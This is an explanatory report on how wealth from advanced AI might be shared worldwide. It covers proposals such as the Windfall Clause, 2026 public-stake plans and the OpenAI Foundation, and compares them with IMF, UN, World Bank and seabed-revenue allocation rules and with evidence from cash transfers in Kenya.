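# How the World Could Decide Together What to Do with AI Wealth

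## What AI wealth might be shared, and what would have to be decided?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may one day earn larger profits than any industry has before. If their systems come to do most paid work, much of the income that now goes to workers will go to the systems' owners, most of whom live in a few rich countries. Since the late 2010s, researchers, politicians and the companies themselves have proposed ways to set aside part of this money for the public. The term "AI wealth" covers all of it, whether it takes the form of profits, company shares or tax revenue.

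A scheme of this kind can serve the citizens of one country or people everywhere. A global fund would hold AI wealth for people in all countries, but none exists as of December 2026. Its advocates have worked out how to raise the money in far more detail than its allocation, meaning who or what receives it. The world has no common government that could decide this, so somebody would first have to choose a procedure for deciding.

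### The Windfall Clause

The best-known scheme for raising money on behalf of the whole world comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a University of Oxford report. It proposes that AI firms sign contracts, while very large profits are still unlikely, to donate a substantial share of their annual profits if those profits ever exceed about 1% of gross world product (the value of everything that all countries produce in a year). World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a single company would have to make about $1.2 trillion in profit in one year to reach the threshold. A shorter version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without AI breakthroughs that transform the economy.

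O’Keefe and colleagues drew up an illustrative schedule that works like income-tax bands. In today's dollars it looks like this:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rough equivalent in 2026 | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
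| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm with profits of 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the rest. The total, about $251 billion, is a tenth of its profit. Split evenly among everyone alive, it would come to about $30 each. O’Keefe and colleagues found no company in history with profits in the 20% band. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had earned more than 0.1% of world output. Several American technology companies now earn around $120 billion a year before tax, which is about where the 1% rate begins and a tenth of what would count as a windfall.

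Firms have the strongest reason to sign early. Today the promise costs a firm little, because the firm will probably never have to keep it, and it earns goodwill from employees, customers and governments at once. Signing early is also easier to defend under American corporate law. Judges in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, treat 10% of taxable income as a rough guide to a reasonable donation, and directors who sign early give away only a small chance of a larger sum. Once a firm can see a windfall coming, the promise becomes expensive and the firm has every reason to refuse.

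O'Keefe and colleagues answer some objections to their proposal better than others. Evasion looks manageable because the contract can cover a firm's subsidiaries, and a firm that sells its AI business to an outsider would book the price as profit and owe its payment on that. Competition is harder to address. Investors may prefer a rival that has not signed, and the more public-spirited firms would then lose the race. O'Keefe and colleagues propose paying the donation in shares that rank behind those of new investors. They accept that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it cannot avoid perverse incentives.

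Enforcement may be the clause's weakest point. A company that earns 1% of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and it could outspend any plaintiff or corrupt the people judging the case. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the body that receives the money an ownership stake in the company and access to the company's AI for use in court, but they concede that this would not remove the danger. The clause also would not give the public any say over the technology itself, since it shares only the profits.

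Another problem is that the bands apply to each firm separately, so the same total profit would yield much less if several firms shared it. One firm with profits of 9% of world output would owe about $1.9 trillion, while ten firms with 0.9% each would owe less than $100 billion in total. The clause therefore fits a world in which one company dominates. *Democratising AI* (2023), a survey of ways to spread the technology's benefits, presents it as a middle-ground answer to the worry that taxes may not be enough against monopoly profits. In 2026 several companies are competing at the frontier, and if that lasts the clause might collect very little.

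O'Keefe and colleagues asked whether every state should get an equal share, whether the money should follow population, and whether poorer states should get more or get it sooner, but they left these questions open. They sketched three organizations that could distribute the money. Experts in fields such as public health and economics would run a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, which would give grants to the most cost-effective projects anywhere. An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, perhaps under a board of governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. The three differ mostly in who decides, and the trust would leave little to argue over except how much to pay and when.

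### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 the discussion moved from promises about future profits to shares in AI companies. A fund that takes shares does not have to wait for a windfall, because a company that makes little or no profit can still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, made the largest proposal. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the biggest American AI companies. The federal government would vote those shares and hold an equal proportion of each company's board seats, so that it could block decisions that harm citizens. The proceeds would go first to direct payments to Americans and later to health care, education and housing. The bill's text came out on June 18, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled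 by Sanders* (2026) lists dividend payments and housing among the fund's uses. Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion, and Cameron (2026), who criticizes the plan in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, uses the same figure.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has proposed a much smaller version, a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to start the fund, after more than a year of talks with White House officials. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* summarises a wider plan that the Financial Times reported in July, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that every leading AI company hand over 5%. The shares would go into a government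 vehicle similar to Alaska's oil fund, which pays dividends to the state's residents. Quartz named Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that would have to join, and added that their consent was unclear and that the deal might need an act of Congress.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reported that President Trump, who agrees with Sanders on very little, was also open to partial public ownership when reporters asked in June. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." The ideas from the politicians and companies are all national, and only the schemes that came out of a university would pay everyone on Earth.

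Sanders wrote that AI companies trained their models on the books, code, art and conversations of many generations, and so the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity". Yet the bill would benefit Americans. This is probably because only the US government can force American companies to give up shares, and the voters who elect it would expect to receive the returns. A global fund would therefore need either a gift from the companies or American consent to send part of the money abroad.

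Critics doubt even a national fund. Cameron objects that AI companies are unlike the industries that usually finance such funds, such as oil in Norway and Alaska. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns part of a company does lose money when it regulates that company strictly. Sanders instead expects public ownership to restrain the companies. The effect depends largely on the size of the stake. With half the votes, the government can block a decision, but with 5% it has an interest in the share price and little power over the company.

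### A pool that already exists

One large pool of AI wealth already exists. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held shares worth about $130 billion, according to its chair, Bret Taylor (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). By the end of that year its holdings had reached about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. These figures come from a tax filing obtained by The New York Times, whose story is excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation is the largest American charity by assets, and its stated mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

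A board and the staff it hires decide how the Foundation spends. The Foundation formally controls the company, since it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but the two boards have nearly the same members. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) found in June that every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher, also had a vote on the company's board. Altman sits on both. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September. The Foundation began searching for an executive director in March and had not named one by the middle of the year. Neither governments nor the people the money should benefit choose any of the directors.

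The OpenAI Foundation's website lists three priority programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, "AI resilience" (protection against possible harms from AI), and help for charities and communities that want to use AI. In March 2026 Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*), as a start on an earlier commitment of $25 billion. The broadcaster WDBO pointed out that the $25 billion commitment had no time frame.

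The OpenAI Foundation is a limited guide to a global fund, because it needed neither the agreement of states nor public acceptance. Its pace of spending is more useful. In 2025 it granted about $41 million to some 200 organisations, or about 0.025% of its assets at the end of the year. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That is still well under 1% of its assets. American law makes private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which here would mean more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and has no such minimum. It has a fair excuse for spending slowly, since it had only $14 million at the start of 2025 and nearly all its wealth is a stake in one company whose shares did not trade publicly when it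 received them, but nobody outside its board can make it spend faster.

### Five decisions

The question "who gets the money?" breaks into at least five decisions, which call for different kinds of knowledge and provoke different quarrels.

Someone has to choose how to invest the fund. A fund that keeps its AI shares, as Sanders's would, keeps its votes and its claim on later profits, but loses heavily if the shares crash. Selling them to buy a broad mix of investments is safer but gives up influence over the companies. The choice is partly a technical matter for investors, but whether to use the votes is a political question.

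The world would also have to decide how much to pay out each year. A spending rule, which is a fixed limit on yearly withdrawals, settles most of the conflict between people alive now and future generations. On a $7 trillion fund, a 3% limit would allow withdrawals of $210 billion a year, and a 5% limit would allow $350 billion. The higher limit would help today's poor more but raise the chance that the fund shrinks.

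How to divide the money between countries is probably the most contentious of the five. If a global fund split $100 billion equally among the 193 member states of the United Nations, each would get about $518 million. That is some $50,000 for every resident of Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, and about 35 cents for every resident of India. Dividing the money by population would give everyone about $12. Dividing it by need would send most of it to the poorest countries, where a dollar does the most good, but O’Keefe and colleagues expected people elsewhere to object if they got nothing. As a compromise, they suggested a set amount for projects in every country, possibly in proportion to population.

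Much of the difficulty is that each person's share of a worldwide division looks small to the people who would otherwise keep the money. The sums below assume populations of about 340 million in the United States and 8.3 billion worldwide.

| Pot of money | Size | Per American | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50% stake | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $840 |
| A 5% stake in the same companies | $700 billion | $2,100 | $84 |
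| Windfall Clause payment, one firm at 2% of world output | $251 billion | $740 | $30 |
| OpenAI Foundation, end of 2025 | $167 billion | $490 | $20 |

The windfall payment would be made every year that companies earned such profits. The other sums are capital, which a fund could spend only once, and selling so many shares would push their price down.

Someone must also decide how to use the money within each country. It could be paid out as cash or spent on clinics and schools, and it could go through the national government or bypass it. Sanders would start with cash and move on to services. The Windfall Trust sketch avoids this decision by making individuals, not states, the beneficiaries, but the trust would still need a way to find and pay every person in countries with weak records or hostile rulers.

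The last decision is what to fund jointly. Some spending, such as research on a disease, early warning of epidemics, and independent tests of AI systems, helps many countries at once and belongs to no country's share. The OpenAI Foundation spends on all of these, and its own board and staff chose the priorities. In a global fund, every dollar spent on joint projects would reduce the money for national shares, and a country without malaria would rank the projects differently from one where children die of it.

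### Ways of deciding, and four tests

Five established methods could take on some part of this work.

- Sovereign wealth funds are investment funds that a state owns, often with money from oil. Professional managers run them under rules that a legislature sets, usually including a limit on what politicians may withdraw.
- In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on them, and the authority pays for the winners from a set part of the public budget. It hands a real spending decision to ordinary people, mostly at the level of a city or a district.
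- Quadratic funding adds a sponsor's money, the matching pool, to small gifts from individuals, under a formula that rewards the number of donors more than the size of their gifts. With a large enough pool, a hundred gifts of $1 to a project would draw $9,900 in matching money, and one gift of $100 would draw nothing.
- Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery, usually with an adjustment so that the group resembles the population. Nobody can campaign for a seat or buy one.
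- A citizens' assembly is a group that sortition has picked and that then hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. The lottery settles who is in the room, and the assembly is what they do there.

Two simpler alternatives would not need most of this process. States could bargain over the money, as they do over many other things, or the fund could pay every person the same amount as a global dividend.

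Four tests matter for any of them. Legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, together with the reasons that would justify that right. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a fund for everybody should give everybody some voice, and they listed elections, a role for international organisations and a right to sue as possible ways to do so. Capture is when a narrow group controls a decision for its own benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to stop powerful actors from steering the money, but they also considered giving the firms some influence over how it is spent, to win their support. The overlap between OpenAI's two boards illustrates the risk of giving firms that influence.

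A method that works for a city, or for a few hundred people in a hall, may not work at the scale of eight billion people and trillions of dollars. Fraud is part of the problem, because one person can exploit a vote or a matching formula by posing as many people. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, and the reward for it grows with the fund.

The remaining test concerns future generations. O'Keefe and colleagues' grant-making sketch leaves open whether the welfare of people not yet born should count. Only the living are beneficiaries of their Windfall Trust, although the trustees may invest for later generations. Unborn people cannot vote, donate or win a seat in a lottery, so someone alive would have to act for them under any of these methods.

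## How do countries divide votes and money between them now?

Governments already divide votes and money through several international bodies, and a new method for a global fund would have to do better than these. Each body has a rule for counting votes. Most also have a formula for splitting money, and whoever holds the votes usually picks it.

### Counting votes

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Important questions need a two-thirds majority, which could be formed by the 129 least populous states, who together have about 8% of the world's people. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, but it sets the UN's budget and each member's dues.

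In the UN General Assembly, many small contributors vote on how to spend the money of a few large ones. The United States pays 22% of the regular budget, while the smallest and poorest members pay as little as 0.001%. In 1985 the US Congress voted to withhold part of the American dues until the large payers had more say. The Assembly kept its voting rule, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on budgets, which in practice gave the large payers a way to block a budget.

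The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, allocates votes by economic weight. Each of its 191 members has a quota, the sum it pays in, measured in the IMF's own unit, the special drawing right (SDR), worth roughly $1.40. A member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus a number of basic votes that is the same for every member. Ethiopia has a quota of SDR 300.7 million and 4,459 votes, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026). Of those votes, 3,007 come from its quota and 1,452 are basic votes. The United States also has 1,452 basic votes, plus about 830,000 from its quota. Ethiopia has 0.09% of all votes and the United States has about 16.5%.

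The IMF's executive board usually works by consensus, and most decisions need only a simple majority if it votes. The IMF's biggest decisions need 85% of the votes. These include changes in quotas, new issues of SDRs, and amendments to its founding articles, which also need approval from three-fifths of the members. All the other members together hold about 83.5% of the votes, so the United States can block any of these decisions alone. The countries of the European Union could do the same if they voted together. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) counted two directors on the board representing 46 African countries, while the United States, China and six other countries each had their own. Sub-Saharan Africa gained a third seat in 2024.

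The American veto is now holding up an IMF reform that would leave that veto intact. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every quota, raising the total from SDR 476.4 billion to about SDR 715 billion. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that because all quotas would rise in proportion, the United States would keep its veto and no country would gain power over another. But no increase takes effect until members with 85% of quotas consent, as the IMF (2025) restated, and the United States holds about 17.4%. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Congress had still not approved the increase, although two successive Treasury secretaries supported it. Some Republicans dislike a promise to revise quotas later in ways that could favour China. The IMF had to extend the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026. A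 global fund with the same rule would depend on Congress in the same way.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria ("the health fund" from here on) gives payers and recipients equal weight. Its board has 20 voting seats, ten for each group. Among the payers, donor governments hold eight seats, private companies hold one, and private foundations hold one. Among the recipients, governments of countries that receive grants hold seven seats, and charities and affected communities hold three. The board tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a motion needs two-thirds of each group, so four votes in either group can block it.

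Donors have accepted this arrangement for more than twenty years. The health fund has paid out over $65 billion since 2002, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). However, donors still have power because they can give less. In November 2025 they pledged about $11 billion towards a target of $18 billion. The recipients' votes protect them from a division they dislike but cannot increase the total. A global fund that owned shares in AI companies would have its own income and would not need to ask donors for money every three years, so recipients with half the seats on its board would probably have more power than they do in the health fund.

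### Formulas for dividing money

IMF members negotiate their quotas, but they start from a formula. In the version adopted in 2008, a country's calculated share is

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

where every term is the country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for local prices (40%), which developing countries had wanted because it makes them look bigger. Openness measures trade and other payments across the border, variability measures how much those payments and capital flows swing, and reserves are the foreign currency the country holds. The power of 0.95 shrinks the largest shares a little, after which the IMF rescales everything to add up to 100%. Neither population nor poverty appears anywhere. Politics also pulls the real quotas away from the formula. China's calculated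 share is about twice its actual 6.4%.

Dividing money by quota makes some sense for ordinary IMF lending, since quotas set what members pay in as well as what they can borrow. It makes much less sense for a gift, which is close to what the IMF gave its members in August 2021. To help countries through the pandemic, it created SDRs worth about $650 billion and credited them to members with no conditions on their use. SDRs are a reserve asset that a government can exchange for dollars or euros, though the government pays interest on what it uses. Each member received about 96% of its quota, which came to about $113 billion for the United States ($340 per American) and $410 million for Ethiopia ($3.40 per Ethiopian). Low-income countries together got about $21 billion, or about 3% of the total. Richer members later promised to pass on about $100 billion, mostly as loans.

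American law probably also influenced the size of the allocation. The Treasury can support a new issue of SDRs without asking Congress as long as the American share stays below the American quota, and an issue of $650 billion kept it just under that limit. Still, using a formula that states had already accepted, even a bad one, was a great advantage. Nobody had to argue about who should get what, so the IMF credited almost every government at once, a few months after the proposal won political backing.

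The World Bank's fund for poor countries, the International Development Association (IDA), has a formula built for aid. Countries qualify mainly if their income per person is below a cutoff, recently about $1,300 a year. In the form IDA adopted in 2017, each eligible country gets a flat base amount, and IDA divides the rest in proportion to

(performance rating)³ × population × (income per person)^−0.125

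The rating is itself a weighted average:

0.68 × governance + 0.24 × other policies + 0.08 × project performance

World Bank staff score each country's policies from 1 to 6. Governance covers areas such as corruption, property rights and the quality of budgeting. "Other policies" covers the economy, trade, finance and social services. Project performance reflects how well the Bank's existing projects in the country are going.

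Because the formula cubes the Bank's rating of a country's government, a country rated 3.5 gets about 59% more per person than one rated 3.0. The exponent on income is so small that a country with half its neighbour's income gets only 9% more. Poverty determines whether a country qualifies, but the amount it then gets per person depends mostly on the Bank's rating.

The argument for this formula is that money achieves more where governments are competent. Burnside and Dollar argued in *Aid, Policies, and Growth* (2000) that aid raised growth in countries with good policies. When Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004) added more years and countries to the analysis, the effect disappeared. One objection to the formula is that people in badly run countries are poor partly because of governments they did not choose, and it cuts their share because of those same governments. IDA has since set aside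 extra money for countries in conflict, which seems to concede part of this objection. Donor governments renegotiate these arrangements every three years.

### Income from the seabed

The closest precedent for AI wealth may be the nickel, cobalt and other metals on the deep ocean floor, outside any country's waters. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared these minerals the "common heritage of mankind". It created the International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, to license mining and share the income fairly, with particular regard to developing countries.

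More than forty years later, the Authority has not settled how to share the money. Its Finance Committee has studied three formulas, which favour poorer countries to different degrees. Another proposal would put the money into a "seabed sustainability fund" for research and other joint purposes instead of dividing it among countries. The committee decides substantive matters by consensus, and the five largest contributors to the budget are guaranteed seats, so they can block a formula here too. By the start of 2026, the Authority had not finished a sharing rule or the mining code that has to come first.

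The convention also contains a smaller, earlier version of the Windfall Clause. A country that extracts oil or minerals from the outer part of its continental shelf, beyond 200 nautical miles, owes nothing for the first five years. It then pays 1% of the value produced, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%, for the Authority to distribute. States agreed to this when such extraction was a distant prospect, and O'Keefe and colleagues hope AI firms will likewise agree to share windfall profits while those are still distant. No country has yet had to pay a significant sum, so it is unclear whether countries will pay when they owe one.

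The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for seabed mining in international waters, and a mining company applied within days. New American rules followed in January 2026. Trump's order also called for a report on whether some international sharing of benefits was feasible, but under American law any sharing would be voluntary. The seabed precedent is discouraging for a global fund. States easily accepted the principle of common ownership while it was worth nothing, but they never agreed on a formula for sharing the money, and the most powerful country stayed out. AI could be easier in one respect, because the money may arrive while the arguments about principle are still fresh.

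### One trillion dollars and four countries

Suppose a global fund makes a single payment of $1 trillion to the whole world. The table covers four countries: Ethiopia (135 million people, poor), The Gambia (2.8 million, poor), the United States (340 million, rich) and Iceland (0.4 million, rich). The last column uses a made-up rule that counts each resident of a country eligible for IDA money as four people. About 1.9 billion people live in those countries. Amounts per person are in brackets.

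| Country | Equal share for each UN member | By IMF quota | By population | By population, poor countries counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | $5.2 billion ($38) | $0.63 billion ($5) | $16 billion ($120) | $39 billion ($286) |
| The Gambia | $5.2 billion ($1,850) | $0.13 billion ($47) | $0.34 billion ($120) | $0.80 billion ($286) |
| United States | $5.2 billion ($15) | $174 billion ($512) | $41 billion ($120) | $24 billion ($71) |
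| Iceland | $5.2 billion ($13,000) | $0.68 billion ($1,700) | $0.05 billion ($120) | $0.03 billion ($71) |

Iceland would get more than Ethiopia under the IMF's quotas, though it has a 300th as many people. Ethiopia would get about 60 times as much under the poverty rule as under the quotas, and the United States would get a seventh as much.

The average UN member has 43 million people, and about four in five members have fewer, so most governments would get more from equal shares per country than from shares by population. If the General Assembly picked the formula, it would probably lean towards the first column, while the IMF's voters would probably lean towards the second. The two population columns suit most of the world's people, but no existing body counts votes in a way that would naturally favour them. A board split like the health fund's might agree on one of them by bargaining,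 since neither side could impose the formula it prefers.

Population also has a practical weakness as a measure, because governments do the counting. Nigeria shares oil revenue among its states partly by population. Its 2006 census led to bitter disputes over the results, and the country had not managed to hold another by 2025.

### Should governments control the money?

The best argument for state control is that a global fund could not work without it. The fund would need the consent of the United States and China, where nearly all the leading AI companies are, and only states can sign treaties, collect taxes and imprison tax evaders. In most countries the government also runs the schools, the clinics and any register of citizens.

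This argument is stronger for raising money than for dividing it. The health fund, for example, relies on states but does not trust them completely. National committees that include officials, charities and patients design the programmes, independent experts review them, and payments depend on results. If the fund does not trust a government with cash, it can pay a UN agency or a charity to do the work.

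Unequal power is one objection to leaving the division to states. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a loop in which countries that lead in AI investment dominate the bodies that write the rules, which protects their lead. The chapter is about regulation, but the IMF's quotas work in a similar way, since countries with larger economies get more votes and can use them to protect their shares. The UN's budget dispute shows that equal votes would not end this, because large payers can still threaten to leave.

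The other objection is that many governments do not answer to their people, and many people distrust their own government. In 2021 the IMF, following its formula, credited Belarus with more than $900 million, a year after the country's ruler crushed mass protests over a rigged election. Afghanistan's share was due the month the Taliban took Kabul, and the IMF withheld it. Both choices are hard to defend to ordinary Belarusians or Afghans, who got nothing to spend in either case.

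*Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) also found direct evidence of theft. It compared World Bank payments to 22 very aid-dependent countries with data on foreign bank deposits. For each dollar of aid, deposits in secretive offshore centres rose by about 7.5 cents, while deposits in other financial centres did not rise. The share that leaked was larger where aid was larger relative to the economy. A loss of 7.5% might be tolerable, but the loss could be higher under an equal-shares payment, which would give The Gambia about twice its yearly national output, far outside the range where anyone has measured leakage.

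Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the objection on principle in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, arguing that every person has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even if they contributed nothing to it. If so, a government can at most pass the benefit on, and paying the government does not satisfy its citizens' claims. One of their several arguments starts from human rights to basic goods such as food and health care. They concede that this argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, so by itself it would favour something like the last column of the table over equal payments to all. They also treat a claim to benefit as separate from a right to say how the technology is governed, and they leave the choice of mechanism open.

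This evidence suggests that a fund would need states to consent to it and supply its money, but that states are much less suited to dividing the money alone. Among existing bodies, the health fund comes closest to a workable compromise. But it spends a few billion dollars a year on three diseases, where success is fairly easy to measure, and AI wealth would have no such agreed purpose.

### What the UN offers on AI money

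In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI recommended a fund to help countries that lack the computers, data and skills to use the technology. The fund would not share out the wealth that AI produces. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that governments then asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options", wording that ruled out a tax.

António Guterres, the Secretary-General, replied in July 2025 with a plan for a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion. It would start with the countries that have the least AI capacity and help them build a minimum of computing power, skills and data over two to four years. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of the beneficiaries would guide the fund, and independent panels would assess the projects. The plan borrows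 much from the health fund, such as paying out money as countries reach agreed targets, but it does not specify how the committee would vote. This is a serious omission, because the health fund's double majority keeps donors from outvoting recipients.

Under the United Nations plan, most of the money would come from governments and charities. The UN also suggested that large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. A similar charge on airline tickets has worked on a smaller scale, raising over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. An African summit resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but the UN noted in its survey of rival efforts that several such announcements came without any clear source of money.

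Guterres repeated the call at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, now with a target of $3 billion, which he described as "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN News, 2026). In July the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish "the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

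That Dialogue, the UN's new forum on AI, was held in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries came and that the co-chairs' summary recorded calls for more investment in computing power and skills. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the forum produces nothing binding and that the summary has less political weight because governments do not negotiate it. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that opening a process to every state makes it legitimate but also makes agreement harder. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

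Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, went furthest towards sharing the gains, proposing a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" in which people everywhere would benefit from AI through health care, social security and housing (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). That same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

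Even if donors fully funded it, the UN's fund would total about 36 cents per person on Earth, or less than 2% of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. It would spend the money on computers and training, and would not give anyone a share of the profits.

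## Why not simply pay everyone the same amount?

A global fund could avoid bargaining between governments by sending money straight to people. If everyone has an equal claim, no committee has to weigh Ethiopia against Iceland or clinics against schools, and lobbyists have little to ask for. Theft is also easier to spot, because a woman who knows she is due $10 this month will notice if she gets $7, while few people can tell whether their government spent an aid grant well. The idea is popular too, with 67% of respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* wanting a global AI fund to pay cash directly. On this view, the world should avoid collective decisions about AI wealth wherever it can, because each one gives someone a chance to capture some of the money.

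### The global dividend

O'Keefe and colleagues only sketched a trust for everyone alive, but an organisation now works on the idea. *The Windfall Trust*, by the Future of Life Institute, describes the nonprofit's research into a fund in which everyone born on Earth would hold a share. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate body, also called the Windfall Trust.

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, proposes paying a global dividend from something like a sovereign wealth fund for humanity. Like Sanders, Yelizarova argues that people are owed a share because AI rests on shared knowledge. The payments would begin in the poorest communities and set an income floor, which would rise and reach more people as the fund grew. Starting small would also let the fund build its payment system and earn trust before it handled large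 sums.

How much a payment helps depends on who receives it. The World Bank (2026) estimated that in 2024, 824 million people lived in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day. According to Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), the estimates in the Bank's latest report are 811 million people in extreme poverty and 3.7 billion living on less than $8.30 a day.

| Yearly payout | Everyone (8.3 billion) | People under $8.30 a day (3.7 billion) | People under $3 a day (811 million) |
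|---|---|---|---|
| $210 billion (3% of a $7 trillion fund) | $25 | $57 | $259 |
| $1 trillion | $120 | $270 | $1,233 |

The payments in the last column would lift some people well above neighbours who started out slightly better off. The $3 line is adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, and a dollar buys roughly two and a half times as much in rural Kenya as in the United States, so $1,233 a year is worth about $8.40 a day there. Someone living on $2.90 would jump to more than $11, while a neighbour on $3.10 would stay at $3.10.

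Topping everyone up to $3 a day would avoid this and cost much less, about $120 billion a year at Kenyan prices if the average poor person is $1 a day short. But the fund would have to know what each person earns, which is nearly impossible where most people farm for themselves, and it would cut a poor person's payment by a dollar for every extra dollar they earned. Paying everyone in a poor district the same amount is less precise but far easier to run. Yelizarova's plan to begin with communities seems closer to this approach.

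### What large cash payments have done

The closest test of a global dividend is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly sends cash to people's phones. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, divided 295 villages at random into four groups:

- In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day for 12 years.
- In 80 villages, every adult got the same daily amount for two years.
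- In 71 villages, every adult got about $500 at once, worth roughly as much as the two years of payments.
- In 100 villages, nobody got anything.

Children get no payment of their own, so the daily amount averages about $130 a year per villager, which is very close to an equal share of $1 trillion.

After nearly two years, the three paid groups had received about the same amount per adult. Villages promised 12 years of payments had 25% more businesses outside farming, and those businesses' revenue after costs had almost doubled. People did not work less overall, although many left paid farm work to work for themselves. Total consumption rose by about 5%, and reports of depression fell substantially.

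The single payment helped businesses at least as much as the promise of 12 years of payments, and the two-year payments helped noticeably less. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that opening a shop takes a large sum up front. People who get a lump sum already have the money, and people who expect 12 years of income have a reason to save for it. People on two-year payments would finish saving at about the time the payments stopped. If so, a dividend would do less good if recipients expected politicians to cut it.

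Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. An outside evaluator quoted in *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* also warned that recipients' reports about themselves could be biased.

Cash can help poor families with little effect on prices and without the harm to neighbours that people often worry about. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) covers 653 Kenyan villages. GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households with thatched roofs, a simple sign of poverty, in randomly chosen villages. The payments equalled about 15% of those villages' annual output. Eighteen months after they began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by 0.1% on average. Each dollar raised local economic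 activity by about $2.50, perhaps because shops and mills had spare capacity, with the average non-farm business serving about two customers an hour.

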